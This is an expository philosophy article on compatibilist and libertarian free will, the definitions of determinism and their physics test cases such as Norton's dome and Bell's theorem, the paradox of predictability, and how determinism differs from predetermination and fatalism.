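# Compatibilist and libertarian free will: what each requires, and how determinism differs from predetermination

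## The positions and what they disagree about

Free will is the control people ordinarily take themselves to have over their own choices. Philosophers disagree about what this control is and whether anyone has it. Much of the modern debate is about whether free will could exist if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together entail its state at every other time. Compatibilists think free will could exist in such a world, and incompatibilists think it could not.

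Ruth is at a staff meeting and thinks the proposed plan is a mistake. She considers saying so, weighs the row she would start against the good it might do, and keeps quiet. Compatibilists and libertarians disagree about what would make that choice free.

One answer is that Ruth kept quiet but could have spoken. Another is that the silence came from her in a way that her heartbeat during the meeting did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) treats these as two separate conceptions of control, one based on having alternatives and the other on being the source of what one does. Many incompatibilists require more than ordinary sourcehood and think Ruth must be the *ultimate* source, meaning that no conditions outside her were already sufficient for what she did.

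Determinism looks like trouble on either conception. If it is true, the state of the world long before Ruth was born, together with the laws, entailed that she would keep quiet. From there an incompatibilist can argue in two ways:

- People act of their own free will only if they could have done otherwise. Under determinism nobody can do otherwise. So under determinism nobody acts of their own free will.
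- People act of their own free will only if they are the ultimate source of what they do. Under determinism nobody is. So, again, nobody acts of their own free will.

Compatibilists have attacked both premises of the argument from alternatives. In the argument from sourcehood, they have nearly always attacked the first premise. They grant that if determinism is true, nobody is the *ultimate* source of their actions, but they deny that free will requires this.

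### The names of the positions

The older classification sorted philosophers by whether they accepted determinism and whether they thought we have free will. Campbell, Mickelson and White (2023), in *A Companion to Free Will*, trace the labels "hard" and "soft" determinist to William James, who in 1884 used "hard" for determinists who deny that we have free will and "soft" for those who affirm it. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, rejected determinism and affirmed free will. Between about 1965 and 1985, a group of philosophers shifted the focus to whether free will and determinism conflict at all, a question one can answer without knowing any physics.

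"Compatibilist" and "soft determinist" mean different things, because a compatibilist may have no opinion on whether determinism is true, or may think it false. A compatibilist may even think that people lack free will for a reason unrelated to determinism. Likewise, an incompatibilist need not be a libertarian or a hard determinist, since someone can be sure that free will and determinism conflict but unsure whether the actual world is deterministic or contains free will.

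One more position completes the list. Impossibilists hold that creatures like us could not have free will in any world, deterministic or not.

| Position | Is free will possible for creatures like us? | Is it possible under determinism? | Do we have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | Yes | Yes | Left open |
| Soft determinism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incompatibilism | Yes | No | Left open |
| Libertarianism | Yes | No | Yes |
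| Hard determinism | Yes | No | No |
| Impossibilism | No | No | No |

Soft and hard determinists also hold that determinism is true, while libertarians must hold that it is false. The contested cells in the table are the "yes" answers that incompatibilists and hard determinists give to the opening question. Under the definition that most philosophers inherited, an incompatibilist could answer "no".

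### Can compatibilism and incompatibilism both be false?

Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, proposed the change behind those cells, and she sets out her reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003). Her apparatus is simple. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Let *F* be the set of worlds where at least one human-like creature has free will, and *D* the set of worlds where determinism is true. The standard definitions are then:

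- Compatibilism: *F* and *D* overlap.
- Incompatibilism: *F* and *D* do not overlap.

On these definitions, exactly one of the two views must be true. The philosopher Galen Strawson argues, roughly, that free will is impossible because people would have to have created their own natures to be free in the sense that matters, and nothing can do that. If he is right, *F* is empty. An empty set overlaps with nothing, so incompatibilism is true by default. Vihvelin thinks this result is wrong, because incompatibilists have traditionally wanted to say that if determinism were true, it would be the reason we lacked free will. On Strawson's argument, determinism is irrelevant, since we would lack free will even in a world of chance.

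Her remedy is a three-fold classification:

- Impossibilism: *F* is empty.
- Incompatibilism: *F* is not empty, but it does not overlap with *D*.
- Compatibilism: *F* and *D* overlap.

Under Vihvelin's definitions, compatibilism and incompatibilism are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true but can both be false. Both are false if impossibilism, the view that free will is impossible, is true. These definitions also help Vihvelin's case by giving incompatibilists more to prove. They must show that free will is possible as well as that it is absent from every deterministic world.

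Mickelson (2015), in *A critique of Vihvelin's Three-fold Classification*, agrees with Vihvelin that the standard definitions lack a "because", but rejects her new definition because it lacks one too. The new definition requires only that some worlds contain free will and that no deterministic world does, which leaves open why deterministic worlds lack it.

Mickelson argues that Vihvelin conflates two questions. The first is whether free will and deterministic laws can exist together. If they cannot, they are *incompossible*. The second is whether deterministic laws are what undermines free will. If they are, Mickelson calls the two *incompatible*. The three-fold classification has no room for some views that this distinction allows. For example, a philosopher might think that deterministic laws destroy free will and also that the laws of nature had to be deterministic. On this view free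 will is impossible because of determinism, yet Vihvelin has to classify the view as impossibilism and deny that it is a form of incompatibilism. Michael McKenna had earlier described someone who thinks that deterministic laws remove free will in one way and indeterministic laws in another. Derk Pereboom comes close to that description. Campbell and colleagues report that he thinks determinism would prevent ordinary humans from being the source of their actions in the way free will requires, and that the realistic alternatives to determinism would not help.

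Neil Levy calls himself a compatibilist even though he thinks free will is impossible and so cannot coexist with determinism. He uses the label because he does not think determinism is what makes free will impossible.

Mickelson seems to have the stronger case in this exchange. The simplest repair, which appears in one of her footnotes, is to add the explanatory claim to Vihvelin's definition, so that incompatibilists hold that determinism *removes* free will. Strawson's argument would then no longer make incompatibilism true by default, and nobody would need to rule that incompatibilists must believe free will is possible. History only partly supports Vihvelin's appeal to tradition. The worry that deterministic laws threaten free will is old, but the word "incompatibilist" apparently first appeared in print in Keith Lehrer's 1960 dissertation, and Lehrer and van Inwagen defined it as only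 the claim that determinism and free will cannot coexist.

The distinction matters when reading arguments, because someone may prove that no deterministic world contains free will without showing that determinism is the reason.

### Free will or moral responsibility?

"Compatibilism" has acquired a larger ambiguity since the 1960s. In a lecture published in *Peter van Inwagen* (Jansen and Näger 2018), van Inwagen, a prominent incompatibilist, says that from the mid-sixties to the mid-eighties almost all analytic philosophers writing in English used "free action" to mean an action whose agent was able to do something else instead. Today some philosophers define free will as being the ultimate source of one's acts, and others as whatever access to alternatives moral responsibility requires. He calls the resulting vocabulary "hopelessly corrupt".

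In 1969 Harry Frankfurt published a thought experiment meant to show that a person can be morally responsible without having been able to do otherwise. It persuaded many compatibilists, who stopped defending the ability to do otherwise and defended responsibility instead. Defining free will as the ability to do otherwise now seemed to settle a live dispute in advance. So, as Campbell and colleagues explain, many philosophers adopted a definition meant to be neutral, in which free will is whatever control a person needs to be morally responsible. They usually mean responsibility in the sense of basic desert, where a person deserves blame or praise just for having done the act, apart from any good the blame or praise would do.

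If responsibility requires free will, the two versions of compatibilism are connected, because anyone who shows that responsibility can exist under determinism has shown that free will can too. Without that requirement, neither version supports the other. John Martin Fischer is the standard example of someone who accepts only one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, he thinks determinism would rule out the control that free will requires but not the weaker control that responsibility requires. He is therefore a compatibilist about responsibility but not about free will in the older sense. The reverse combination is also possible, since someone might think free will is compatible with determinism and still doubt, on ethical grounds, that anyone is ever responsible.

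When a philosopher says that compatibilism is true, the reader has to find out which claim is meant. A compatibilist of the newer kind may say that Ruth is to blame for her silence while conceding that, if determinism is true, she was not able to speak. An older compatibilist would never have conceded that. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, still defends the older link between blame and ability, arguing that people are responsible for what they have done only if on some occasion they were able to act otherwise.

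### Is the dispute merely verbal?

This much trouble over words might make one suspect that the two sides have been talking past each other, and a theory of the word "can" adds to that suspicion. David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer proposed that saying someone can do something means that her doing it is consistent with certain facts, and that the context of the conversation determines which facts are relevant.

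Vihvelin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a native speaker of Estonian. She can speak Finnish if the relevant facts are that the languages are close and she would learn it quickly, but she can't if they include that she has not learned it yet and somebody needs an interpreter today. The two answers don't contradict each other because they concern different sets of facts.

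In the meeting example, Ruth's speaking up is consistent with her having a working voice, knowing the language and having the floor. If determinism is true, it is not consistent with the entire past and all the laws of nature. On this account, a compatibilist who says "she could have spoken" is considering only the first few facts, while an incompatibilist who says "she couldn't" is considering the entire past and the laws. Both would be right, so they would have no disagreement.

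Van Inwagen rejects this. He says the debate is about what ordinary speakers mean by "able" when they are deliberating and believe that they are able to take each of their options. Compatibilists assert that people under determinism are sometimes able, in that sense, to do what they do not do, and incompatibilists deny the same proposition. He gives Lewis as an example of an opponent and says that one of the two of them is wrong, though neither is making a simple mistake.

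In his 2015 Münster lecture, published by Jansen and Näger, van Inwagen proposes using promises to specify the sense of "able". Suppose Alice will lose her job unless Tim drives her to work tomorrow. Tim is in a position to promise her the lift only if he believes he is able to give it, and this is the sense of "able" that van Inwagen means. A concert pianist stranded on an island with no piano is able to play in one sense, but he is in no position to promise a recital this evening.

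He then restates the whole problem without the words "free", "freedom" or "moral responsibility". It runs roughly like this:

1. There are powerful arguments that if determinism is true, nobody who is deciding between incompatible courses of action is ever able to take each of them.
2. There are powerful arguments that the same holds if determinism is false.
3. There are powerful arguments that the bad results of a decision can be somebody's fault only if people deciding between courses of action are sometimes able to take each of them.
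4. Yet it seems obvious that some bad things are somebody's fault.

If all the arguments in the first three steps succeed, nothing is ever anyone's fault. Either at least one of those arguments contains a mistake, or the obvious claim in step four is false. Van Inwagen calls this the Culpability Problem and says he has given up on it because it is too hard for him.

His restatement does show that a real disagreement remains when the vocabulary changes, and it also shows which disputes are verbal. He argues that "free will" is a philosophers' term of art, and that two people who argue over what it *really* is are like two people who argue over what "realism" really is when each has defined it differently. (The everyday phrase "of her own free will" just means that nobody coerced her, and no one disputes that this happens.) "Able", however, is an ordinary word, so there can be a right answer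 about what it means.

The appeal to promises does not settle the matter in van Inwagen's favor. A follower of Lewis can reply that someone who makes a promise is thinking about things like cars and alarm clocks, never about the state of the universe before there were people. If those everyday facts are the ones that count, then people under determinism often are able to do otherwise in the ordinary sense, and compatibilism about that ability is true. The theory of what "can" means would then support compatibilism rather than dissolve the dispute. It dissolves the dispute only if one also grants that philosophers discussing determinism have changed the subject, which van Inwagen denies.

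His version has a drawback too, because it leaves out sourcehood. It covers only half of the problem for philosophers who think that free will depends on where an action comes from.

### How philosophers divide

The best figures come from a survey that the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran for PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy, in 2009 and again in 2020. For the second round, Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 philosophers around the world who work or publish in English, and 1,785 of them (23 percent) completed it. PhilPapers' *Free will* results cover 1,758 respondents:

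| Answer in 2020 | Share who accept it or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% |

Most of the others were undecided (4.6 percent), preferred an alternative view (2.6 percent) or thought the question too unclear to answer (2.5 percent).

Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing these headline figures with those from 2009, because the 2020 survey reached a much broader population and made it easier to endorse several answers. Among comparable departments, the change was small: compatibilism rose from 59.1 to 62.8 percent, libertarianism fell from 13.8 to 12.8 percent, and the denial of free will fell from 12.2 to 10.0 percent. Libertarianism is noticeably more popular in the wider group than in those departments, which are mostly research-heavy. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers took part, so differences of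 a few points deserve little weight.

The 59 percent is also hard to interpret because the question offered three labels, "libertarianism, no free will, or compatibilism", and a respondent could choose "compatibilism" with either free will or moral responsibility in mind. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vihvelin reports a growing consensus that under determinism nobody can do anything other than what they actually do. That is hard to reconcile with a large compatibilist majority, unless many of those compatibilists think responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. "No free will" also covers different views, since a hard determinist and an impossibilist would both choose it but disagree about whether determinism matters.

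## What determinism says and does not say

Philosophers call the definition of determinism used so far the *entailment definition*, because it is about what one state of the world and the laws together entail. Most writers on free will use some version of it. David Lewis and the philosopher of physics John Earman instead define determinism as true if any two possible worlds with our laws that are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at every other time. Vihvelin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the Lewis/Earman definition as stronger, because every world that satisfies it also satisfies the entailment definition, but a world can satisfy the entailment definition without satisfying the Lewis/Earman one.

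### A world with four states

Suppose a world has only four possible states, A, B, C and D. Time passes in ticks, beginning with a first tick, and the only law is a rule that takes each state to the next. Here are three such rules:

| State now | Next state under Rule 1 | Next state under Rule 2 | Next state under Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | B |
| B | C | C | A |
| C | D | A | C or D |
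| D | A | A | D |

Rule 1 is deterministic under both definitions. If the world is in C, D comes next and, unless this is the first tick, B came before. The rule allows four histories, one for each starting state, and no two share a state at the same tick.

Under Rule 3, a world that starts in A alternates between A and B forever. Its state at any tick, together with the rule, entails its state at every other tick, so it satisfies the entailment definition. But two other worlds under Rule 3 can both start in C, with one staying in C and the other moving to D. Because they match at the first tick and differ at the second, Rule 3 is not deterministic on the Lewis/Earman definition, even for the world that alternates between A and B. The entailment definition compares one world with all the others that share its laws, while the Lewis/Earman definition compares every pair of worlds that share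 those laws. People who worry about free will are mostly concerned with their own world, so the entailment definition, though weaker, is enough to raise the problem.

Rule 2 sends both C and D to A. If the world is in A now, the rule fixes its whole future (B, then C, then A again) but not its past, since the previous state could have been C or D. Similarly, pressing "clear" on a pocket calculator makes the display show 0 whatever it showed before.

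Determinism can hold in one direction of time and fail in the other, as Earman (2006) points out in *Aspects of Determinism in Modern Physics*. He adds that nearly all plausible candidates for fundamental laws are symmetric in time, meaning that if a history obeys the laws, the same history run backwards does too. Such laws are deterministic towards the future if and only if they are deterministic towards the past. Many philosophers define determinism only in the forward direction, because that is the direction that seems to threaten free will.

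The state has to be *complete*. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, imagines Mary, who notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would, because the starlight had not yet reached the solar system. To determine what Mary does tonight, the state a month earlier has to include everything within a light-month of her.

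Whether a world is deterministic also depends on what counts as a law. If a "law" could be a list of everything that happens, every world would be deterministic, even one full of chance, because the list would entail each event. Chen (2024), in *Strong Determinism*, concludes that determinism is a substantial claim only because we expect the laws to be simple. Scott Aaronson makes a similar complaint in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). A religious person might believe that all events are written in an encyclopedia that only God can read, and no discovery could count against this belief. Aaronson thinks a determinism that nothing could refute couldn't threaten any free will worth talking about.

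Steward (2021), in *What Is Determinism?*, argues that the entailment definition does not capture what people fear about determinism. Entailment is a relation between statements, but people fear that what has already happened *makes* the rest happen. She proposes that determinism should mean that the facts at any time causally, physically or naturally necessitate every later fact, which is a stronger claim. On a view of laws that goes back to Hume, laws are just the best summary of everything that happens, including human actions. The past and such a summary could together entail that Ruth keeps quiet at her meeting without anything forcing her to.

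Steward has probably identified the common worry correctly, but incompatibilists lose little by using the weaker definition. Steward thinks necessitation probably brings the entailments with it. If it does, an argument that free will is incompatible with the entailments also applies to worlds where the past necessitates the future. Compatibilists have more reason to be careful, because showing that Ruth could be free in a world with only the entailments does not show that she could be free in one where the past necessitates her actions.

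### Causes, souls and necessity

Every event could have a cause even if determinism were false, because a cause need not guarantee its effect. Vihvelin reports that philosophers now generally accept this, though older writers often assumed that determinism and "every event has a cause" were the same claim. Suppose a faulty switch gives a lamp a 90 percent chance of lighting, and nothing in the world settles whether it lights on a given occasion. If Ruth presses the switch and the lamp lights, her press caused it to light, even though the same press in exactly the same circumstances might have failed.

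Whether determinism implies that every event has a cause is less clear, because the answer depends on which theory of causation is right. Under Rule 1, tomorrow's state entails today's just as today's entails tomorrow's, but nobody would say that tomorrow causes today. Causes can also be much less alarming than distant states of the world. In another of Hoefer's examples, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on, he is a bit thirsty and he enjoyed doing the same on other Saturdays. These look like his reasons for going, unlike the state of the world in 1900.

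Whether determinism is true is also a separate question from whether everything is physical. People might have immaterial souls that obey strict laws, so that a soul in a given condition always feels fear when it perceives a snake. That world could be deterministic even though not everything in it is physical. A world that contained only radium atoms, with laws that set only the probability of their decaying, would be wholly physical but indeterministic.

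Nor does determinism imply that whatever happens *had* to happen. Rule 1 settles what follows A, but it doesn't settle that the world starts in A, and nothing about determinism implies that Rule 1 had to be the law. Only a conditional is necessary. Let S be an early state of the world, L the laws, Q Ruth's keeping quiet, and □ "necessarily". Determinism gives:

□((S and L) → Q)

Getting from there to □Q also requires □(S and L), which determinism does not imply. That premise follows from necessitarianism, Spinoza's view that nothing could have been otherwise. An incompatibilist doesn't need necessitarianism, because Ruth has no say over the early universe or its laws, whether or not they could have been different.

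Chen describes an intermediate possibility, a *strongly deterministic* world, whose laws permit exactly one history. One could make Newtonian mechanics strongly deterministic by adding a law that lists the position and momentum of every particle at some moment, but nobody would accept such an enormous list as a law. Chen argues that a version of many-worlds quantum mechanics is strongly deterministic because it includes a simple law about the first state of the universe. Even then, the laws themselves might have been different.

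Determinism does not mean that our choices make no difference, though Vihvelin says this is a common first reaction to it. If determinism is true, Ruth's silence follows from the distant past by way of her weighing a row against the good she might do. If she had decided, under the same laws, that the plan was worth a row, she would normally have spoken. Fatalism is the idea that something will happen whatever anyone does, and something other than deterministic laws, such as the will of a god, would have to make that true.

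### Determinism without predictability

Determinism could be true even if no one could predict the future. A predictor would have to find out the present state of the world, know the laws of nature and finish the calculation in time, and determinism guarantees none of that. People have tended to equate determinism with predictability since the early nineteenth century, when Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one moment. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence if it could do the calculations.

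Hoefer's example is a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. The ball obeys Newton's laws exactly. Two shots at slightly different angles start out close together, but each collision with the obstacle spreads them further apart. If each collision doubles the gap, an initial gap of one billionth of the table's length grows to the full length after thirty collisions, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. Systems that magnify small differences in this way are *chaotic*.

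This makes it hard to tell determinism from chance by watching. If someone records only which quarter of the table the ball is in every thirty seconds, the record will look random. The philosopher Patrick Suppes argued from mathematical results of this kind that some processes fit a deterministic model and a chance-based one equally well, however many observations anyone makes. He concluded that observation can refute neither determinism nor its denial. John Winnie disputes that conclusion. The billiard table suggests a reason, since recording the ball's position every tenth of a second on a grid of two-centimeter squares gives a sequence that is far from random.

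A pseudo-random number generator is unpredictable for a simpler reason, which is that observers can't see how it works. It is a program that starts from a number, the *seed*, and applies the same arithmetic repeatedly. For example, it might multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. A seed of 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. Real generators use far larger numbers. Anyone who knows the rule and the seed can predict every number, but someone who sees only the output may have no idea what comes next. *Free Will and Physics* makes the same point with a box of cogs. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each give the box ten billion internal states, and its behavior baffles anyone who can't look inside.

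Knowing everything about a system is not always enough to predict what it will do. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a device with a red light and a green light. The device receives a prediction of which light it will turn on, then turns on the other one. Anyone who knows a little electronics could build it. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) puts the problem in symbols, where A is what the machine does, either 0 or 1, and P is the prediction, which the predictor must write down at a set time and show to the machine.

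1. For the prediction to be correct, P = A.
2. The machine does the opposite of what it is shown, so A = not-P.
3. The predictor therefore has to solve P = not-P, which has no solution.

More information doesn't help the predictor write a correct prediction. Suppose everyone knows that the predictor writes 0 when it can't find an answer. Then everyone, including the predictor, knows that the machine will do 1. But the predictor still can't write 1, because the machine does the opposite of what the predictor writes. Everything here is determined from the start, and an observer outside the universe could predict all of it, because the machine would never see that prediction. Rummens and Cuypers explain that a prediction made inside the world is different because it is itself a physical event, which can affect the event it predicts.

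Dorst wants a deeper explanation of why nobody inside the world could know enough to beat the machine. He argues that the puzzle favors the Humean view of laws. If laws summarize the whole of history, including the future, then someone who has yet to meet the machine can't already know what the laws are. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one simple machine. As Dorst acknowledges, one can reply that a logical impossibility needs no further explanation. Alan Turing used a similar construction to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and computer scientists did not think the result needed a metaphysical explanation.

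Michael Scriven, who wrote about the puzzle in the 1960s, thought it showed that human behavior is essentially unpredictable. But a two-light box has the same property, so the puzzle can't show anything special about humans.

Accurate prediction is also possible if determinism is false. If radium atoms decay by chance, nobody can predict when a particular atom will decay, but physicists can predict very accurately how much of a large lump will be left in a century.

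### Two ways determinism can be false

Determinism requires laws that leave nothing to chance and apply to everything. Vihvelin's entry distinguishes two ways a world can fail to be deterministic. Some of its fundamental laws may be probabilistic, giving only the chances of what comes next, or there may be things that no law covers, not even a probabilistic one. In the four-state world, a law under which C stays C half the time and becomes D half the time would be probabilistic. If no law at all covered what follows C, the laws would have a gap.

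Some libertarians have thought that free actions fall into such a gap, so that no law covers them. Others require only that the laws be probabilistic and that chance enter at the right place in a decision. So a person can reject determinism without holding that human behavior lies outside science.

Determinism can also fail in trivial ways. Hoefer imagines a world that is perfectly deterministic except that, once every thousand years, a few particles pop into existence somewhere within a thousand light-years. Determinism is strictly false there, but that gives someone worried about free will no reason to feel better.

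### What physics supports

Classical mechanics is usually treated as the model of a deterministic theory, but it allows some cases that seem to conflict with determinism. It sets no limit on speed, and in 1992 Zhihong Xia showed that gravity among just five bodies can accelerate an object so much that it escapes to infinity in a finite time. Newton's laws also hold with time reversed, so they allow an object to arrive from infinity with nothing in the earlier state of the system to predict it. Philosophers call these arrivals "space invaders".

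John Norton's dome is a simpler case. A ball rests on the exact top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. In suitable units, if r is the ball's distance from the top, its acceleration is √r. One solution is that r stays at 0 forever. Another is that the ball sits still until some moment T and then slides off, with its distance at each later time t given by:

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

T can be any moment, and the ball can go in any direction. The earlier state of the world determines neither. Newton's equations usually have only one solution for given starting conditions, but Earman notes that there can be more than one if the force does not satisfy certain continuity conditions. The force here does not satisfy them because it grows infinitely steeply at the top.

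The dome doesn't fit neatly into either of Vihvelin's two kinds of failure. Newton's laws apply to the ball, but they don't entail when it will move or give the chances of its moving at any particular time. David Malament and others doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Most of these cases rely on something physically suspicious, like unlimited speeds or point-sized particles, though Hoefer thinks it is hard to imagine any recognizable physics that avoids all such idealizations.

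Relativity gives mixed results for determinism. Special relativity rules out space invaders because nothing can travel faster than light. But some solutions of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, contain *naked singularities*, places where the equations break down without a black hole's horizon to hide them. Anything might come out of one. Physicists hope to show that collapsing stars never produce them, but Hoefer reports no general and convincing proof.

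General relativity also raises a more philosophical problem. For any solution, there is another that places the contents of some future region at different points of spacetime, although no observation could tell the two apart. Whether this violates determinism depends on whether the two solutions count as different worlds. *Deterministic Theories* (2025) argues that disputes like this one have obscured a fairly clear notion of determinism, since scientists seem able to tell which theories are deterministic without any theory of when worlds "agree".

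Quantum mechanics can be interpreted as deterministic, although many people believe it has refuted determinism. Its basic law, the Schrödinger equation, is normally taken to be deterministic. Chance comes in only if one adds, as the once-standard Copenhagen interpretation does, that measurement interrupts the evolution the equation describes and makes the system "collapse" at random into one outcome. On the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse. Every outcome occurs in its own branch of the world, and the whole evolves deterministically. In 1952 David Bohm developed another deterministic version, in which particles always have definite positions and an extra equation governs their motion. With suitable assumptions about the starting positions, Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as the standard one.

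So the experiments that confirm ordinary quantum mechanics can't decide between chance and determinism. Bohm's theory has a serious weakness, though. David Wallace argues that it cannot yet replace the quantum field theories behind modern particle physics, and one extension of it, John Bell's, gives up determinism. The many-worlds interpretation is therefore probably the determinist's best option. None of these theories is a final theory of physics, and nobody knows whether our world is deterministic.

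Some physicists have argued against deterministic quantum theory on the grounds that it would leave no room for free will. Marletto and Vedral (2022), in *Unpredictability is perfectly possible in a deterministic universe*, reply that the concept of free will is too vague to count against a physical theory. The physicists' argument also assumes incompatibilism.

### "Free choice" in Bell's theorem

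Physicists do use the words "free choice" in a technical sense, and it is easy to read too much into them. In 1964 John Bell proved that a large class of theories cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics. In the experiments that test this, a source sends two linked particles to distant stations. At each station an experimenter picks a setting for the detector, x or y, and records an outcome, a or b. Let λ stand for any hidden facts about the particles. Bell's target is any theory on which:

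P(a, b | x, y) = Σ P(a | x, λ) P(b | y, λ) P(λ)

The sum runs over the possible values of λ. In words, each outcome depends only on the hidden facts and the setting at its own station. The formula also takes for granted that the settings tell you nothing about the hidden facts:

P(λ | x, y) = P(λ)

This is the "free choice" assumption. A drug trial needs a similar assumption, because its results will be misleading if the doctor's choice of who gets the drug depends on how ill the patients already are.

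*Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments run in 2016 in which people supplied the settings. About 100,000 volunteers played an online game that rewarded unpredictable typing, and their 97,347,490 zeros and ones went to 13 experiments around the world. The volunteers chose 0 about 52 percent of the time and switched digits more often than a random sequence would. These patterns did not spoil the tests, because the settings need only be independent of λ. Most of the experiments strongly violated the limits that Bell's class of theories must obey.

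Abellán and colleagues overstate their case when they say that their results are in strong disagreement with causal determinism. The experiments assume, but cannot show, that the volunteers' choices were independent of the hidden facts. Bohm's theory is deterministic and predicts the same violations, because it allows what happens at one station to affect the other instantly. The researchers also concede that their sense of "free" is more mathematical than philosophical.

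*J.S. Bell's Concept of Local Causality* (2007) quotes Bell's view that devices such as computers, not only people, could provide settings "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand". A fully deterministic computer can be free in this sense, as long as whatever determines its output has nothing to do with the particles.

Some physicists would rather drop the independence assumption, a position called *superdeterminism*. Bell seems to have thought that this would rule out free will. Huw Price, in *Locality, Independence and the Pro-Liberty Bell*, replies that the determinism involved would be no more severe than Laplace's, which compatibilists have long thought harmless. That seems right about free will, but a theory in which particles' properties are correlated with the choices of 100,000 gamers would need a good explanation of the correlation.

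Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, use a more demanding sense of "free". A choice is free, for them, if it is not a function of anything that happened earlier. Their theorem is roughly that if experimenters have this freedom, so do particles. It rests on a kind of particle whose "squared spin", measured along three perpendicular directions, always comes out as two 1s and a 0. The argument goes like this:

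1. There is a set of 33 directions to which nobody can assign 1s and 0s in advance so that every perpendicular trio comes out right.
2. Two twinned particles always give the same answer when measured along the same direction, however far apart they are.
3. The experimenters can choose any of the relevant directions, and neither one's choice affects the other's particle.
4. If the particles' answers were functions of earlier facts, those functions would provide exactly the assignment that step 1 rules out.

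So the particles' responses are not functions of earlier facts. The theorem doesn't refute a determinist, who will say that the experimenters' choices were also functions of the past and so were never free in Conway and Kochen's sense. Conway and Kochen allow that a pseudo-random number generator could pick the directions instead, if we assume the particles have no access to its program. But they add that somebody would still have to choose the generator freely. Kochen's *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) gives a proof that doesn't use choice or free will.

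Freedom in Conway and Kochen's sense, which they also apply to particles, differs from the control that philosophers argue about. Nobody thinks that a particle deserves praise for its responses or could have reconsidered them. Ruth's decision to keep quiet might depend entirely on her character and upbringing. It would then be unfree by Conway and Kochen's definition, but a compatibilist could still call it free. Conway and Kochen describe compatibilism as a "now unnecessary" attempt to make room for free will in a deterministic world. But compatibilists need not think that our world is deterministic, so evidence against determinism does not make their view unnecessary.

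## Predetermination, fate, foreknowledge and design

Some writers use "predetermined" to mean "determined". Others use it to mean something stronger, that someone or something decided in advance how events would go. The sentence "if determinism is true, Ruth's silence was predetermined" is therefore ambiguous. It is true if "predetermined" means only that earlier conditions and the laws of nature entailed her silence. But determinism doesn't imply that somebody arranged for her to keep quiet, since deterministic laws could hold in a world where nobody planned or foresaw anything.

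"Fatalism" also has several meanings. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, lists three: accepting determinism and concluding that there is no human freedom, worrying that God's foreknowledge fixes the future, and thinking that human choices have no influence on what happens. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) objects that Craig's article conflates different ideas. In philosophy, a fatalist usually argues from truths about the future that nobody is ever able to act otherwise.

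### Kant on grounds that lie in the past

Immanuel Kant complained about this vocabulary in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He defined determinism as the thesis that inner, sufficient grounds determine the will, and he saw no difficulty in reconciling it with freedom. He did see a difficulty with *predeterminism*, the thesis that the grounds of a voluntary action lie in earlier time. Earlier time is "no longer within our power", but freedom requires that both the act and its opposite be in the person's power at the moment of acting. Kant thought we would never understand how predeterminism and freedom could be compatible.

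Kant's test case is God, whom he calls free even though God is a necessary being whose acts are not matters of chance. There is no before and after in God, so nothing earlier could determine what he does. Kant concludes that freedom is "absolute spontaneity", the power to begin something from oneself, rather than the absence of determining grounds. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, takes this to mean that freedom in Kant's deepest sense need not involve alternatives, because God can only do what is best. On Pereboom's reading, human beings have the additional power to act or refrain.

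Kant did not think our actions are free just because their causes are inside us. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that if earlier causes produced the inner states that move us, our freedom would be no better than that of a turnspit, a roasting device that turns by itself once wound up. Kant thought freedom required a beginning outside time, but a compatibilist can answer that a turnspit lacks other things too, such as the ability to consider whether to stop.

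What Kant called predeterminism is close to what philosophers now call determinism, except that it has a direction in time. Under the modern definition, later states entail earlier ones as well as the reverse, though hardly anyone worries that the future determines what they do now. The "pre-" in "predetermined" specifies that the past determines the future. According to Kant, this direction matters because the past is beyond anyone's control by the time they act.

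Under determinism, the complete state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, settles what happens at every other time. People often say that everything was settled at the Big Bang, but the state of the world last Tuesday would settle it equally well. If the world had no beginning, there was no first moment at which anything was settled.

### What it is to determine a result

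The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a more general account in a 1971 lecture, *Causality and Determination*. She pointed out that people use "determined" and "caused" interchangeably, even though a thing may be determined before it happens but has not been caused until it does. On her account, calling a result determined means that something earlier ruled out all but one of a range of possibilities. For example, two parents might be able to have children with either brown or blue eyes, but once a sperm has fertilized an egg, only one color remains possible for that child.

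Carr (2022), in *Causality, determination and necessitation in free human action*, restates the account in two conditions. X determines Y if:

- taking X as given is not already taking Y as given, and
- once X is given, nothing else in the range of possibilities could happen instead of Y.

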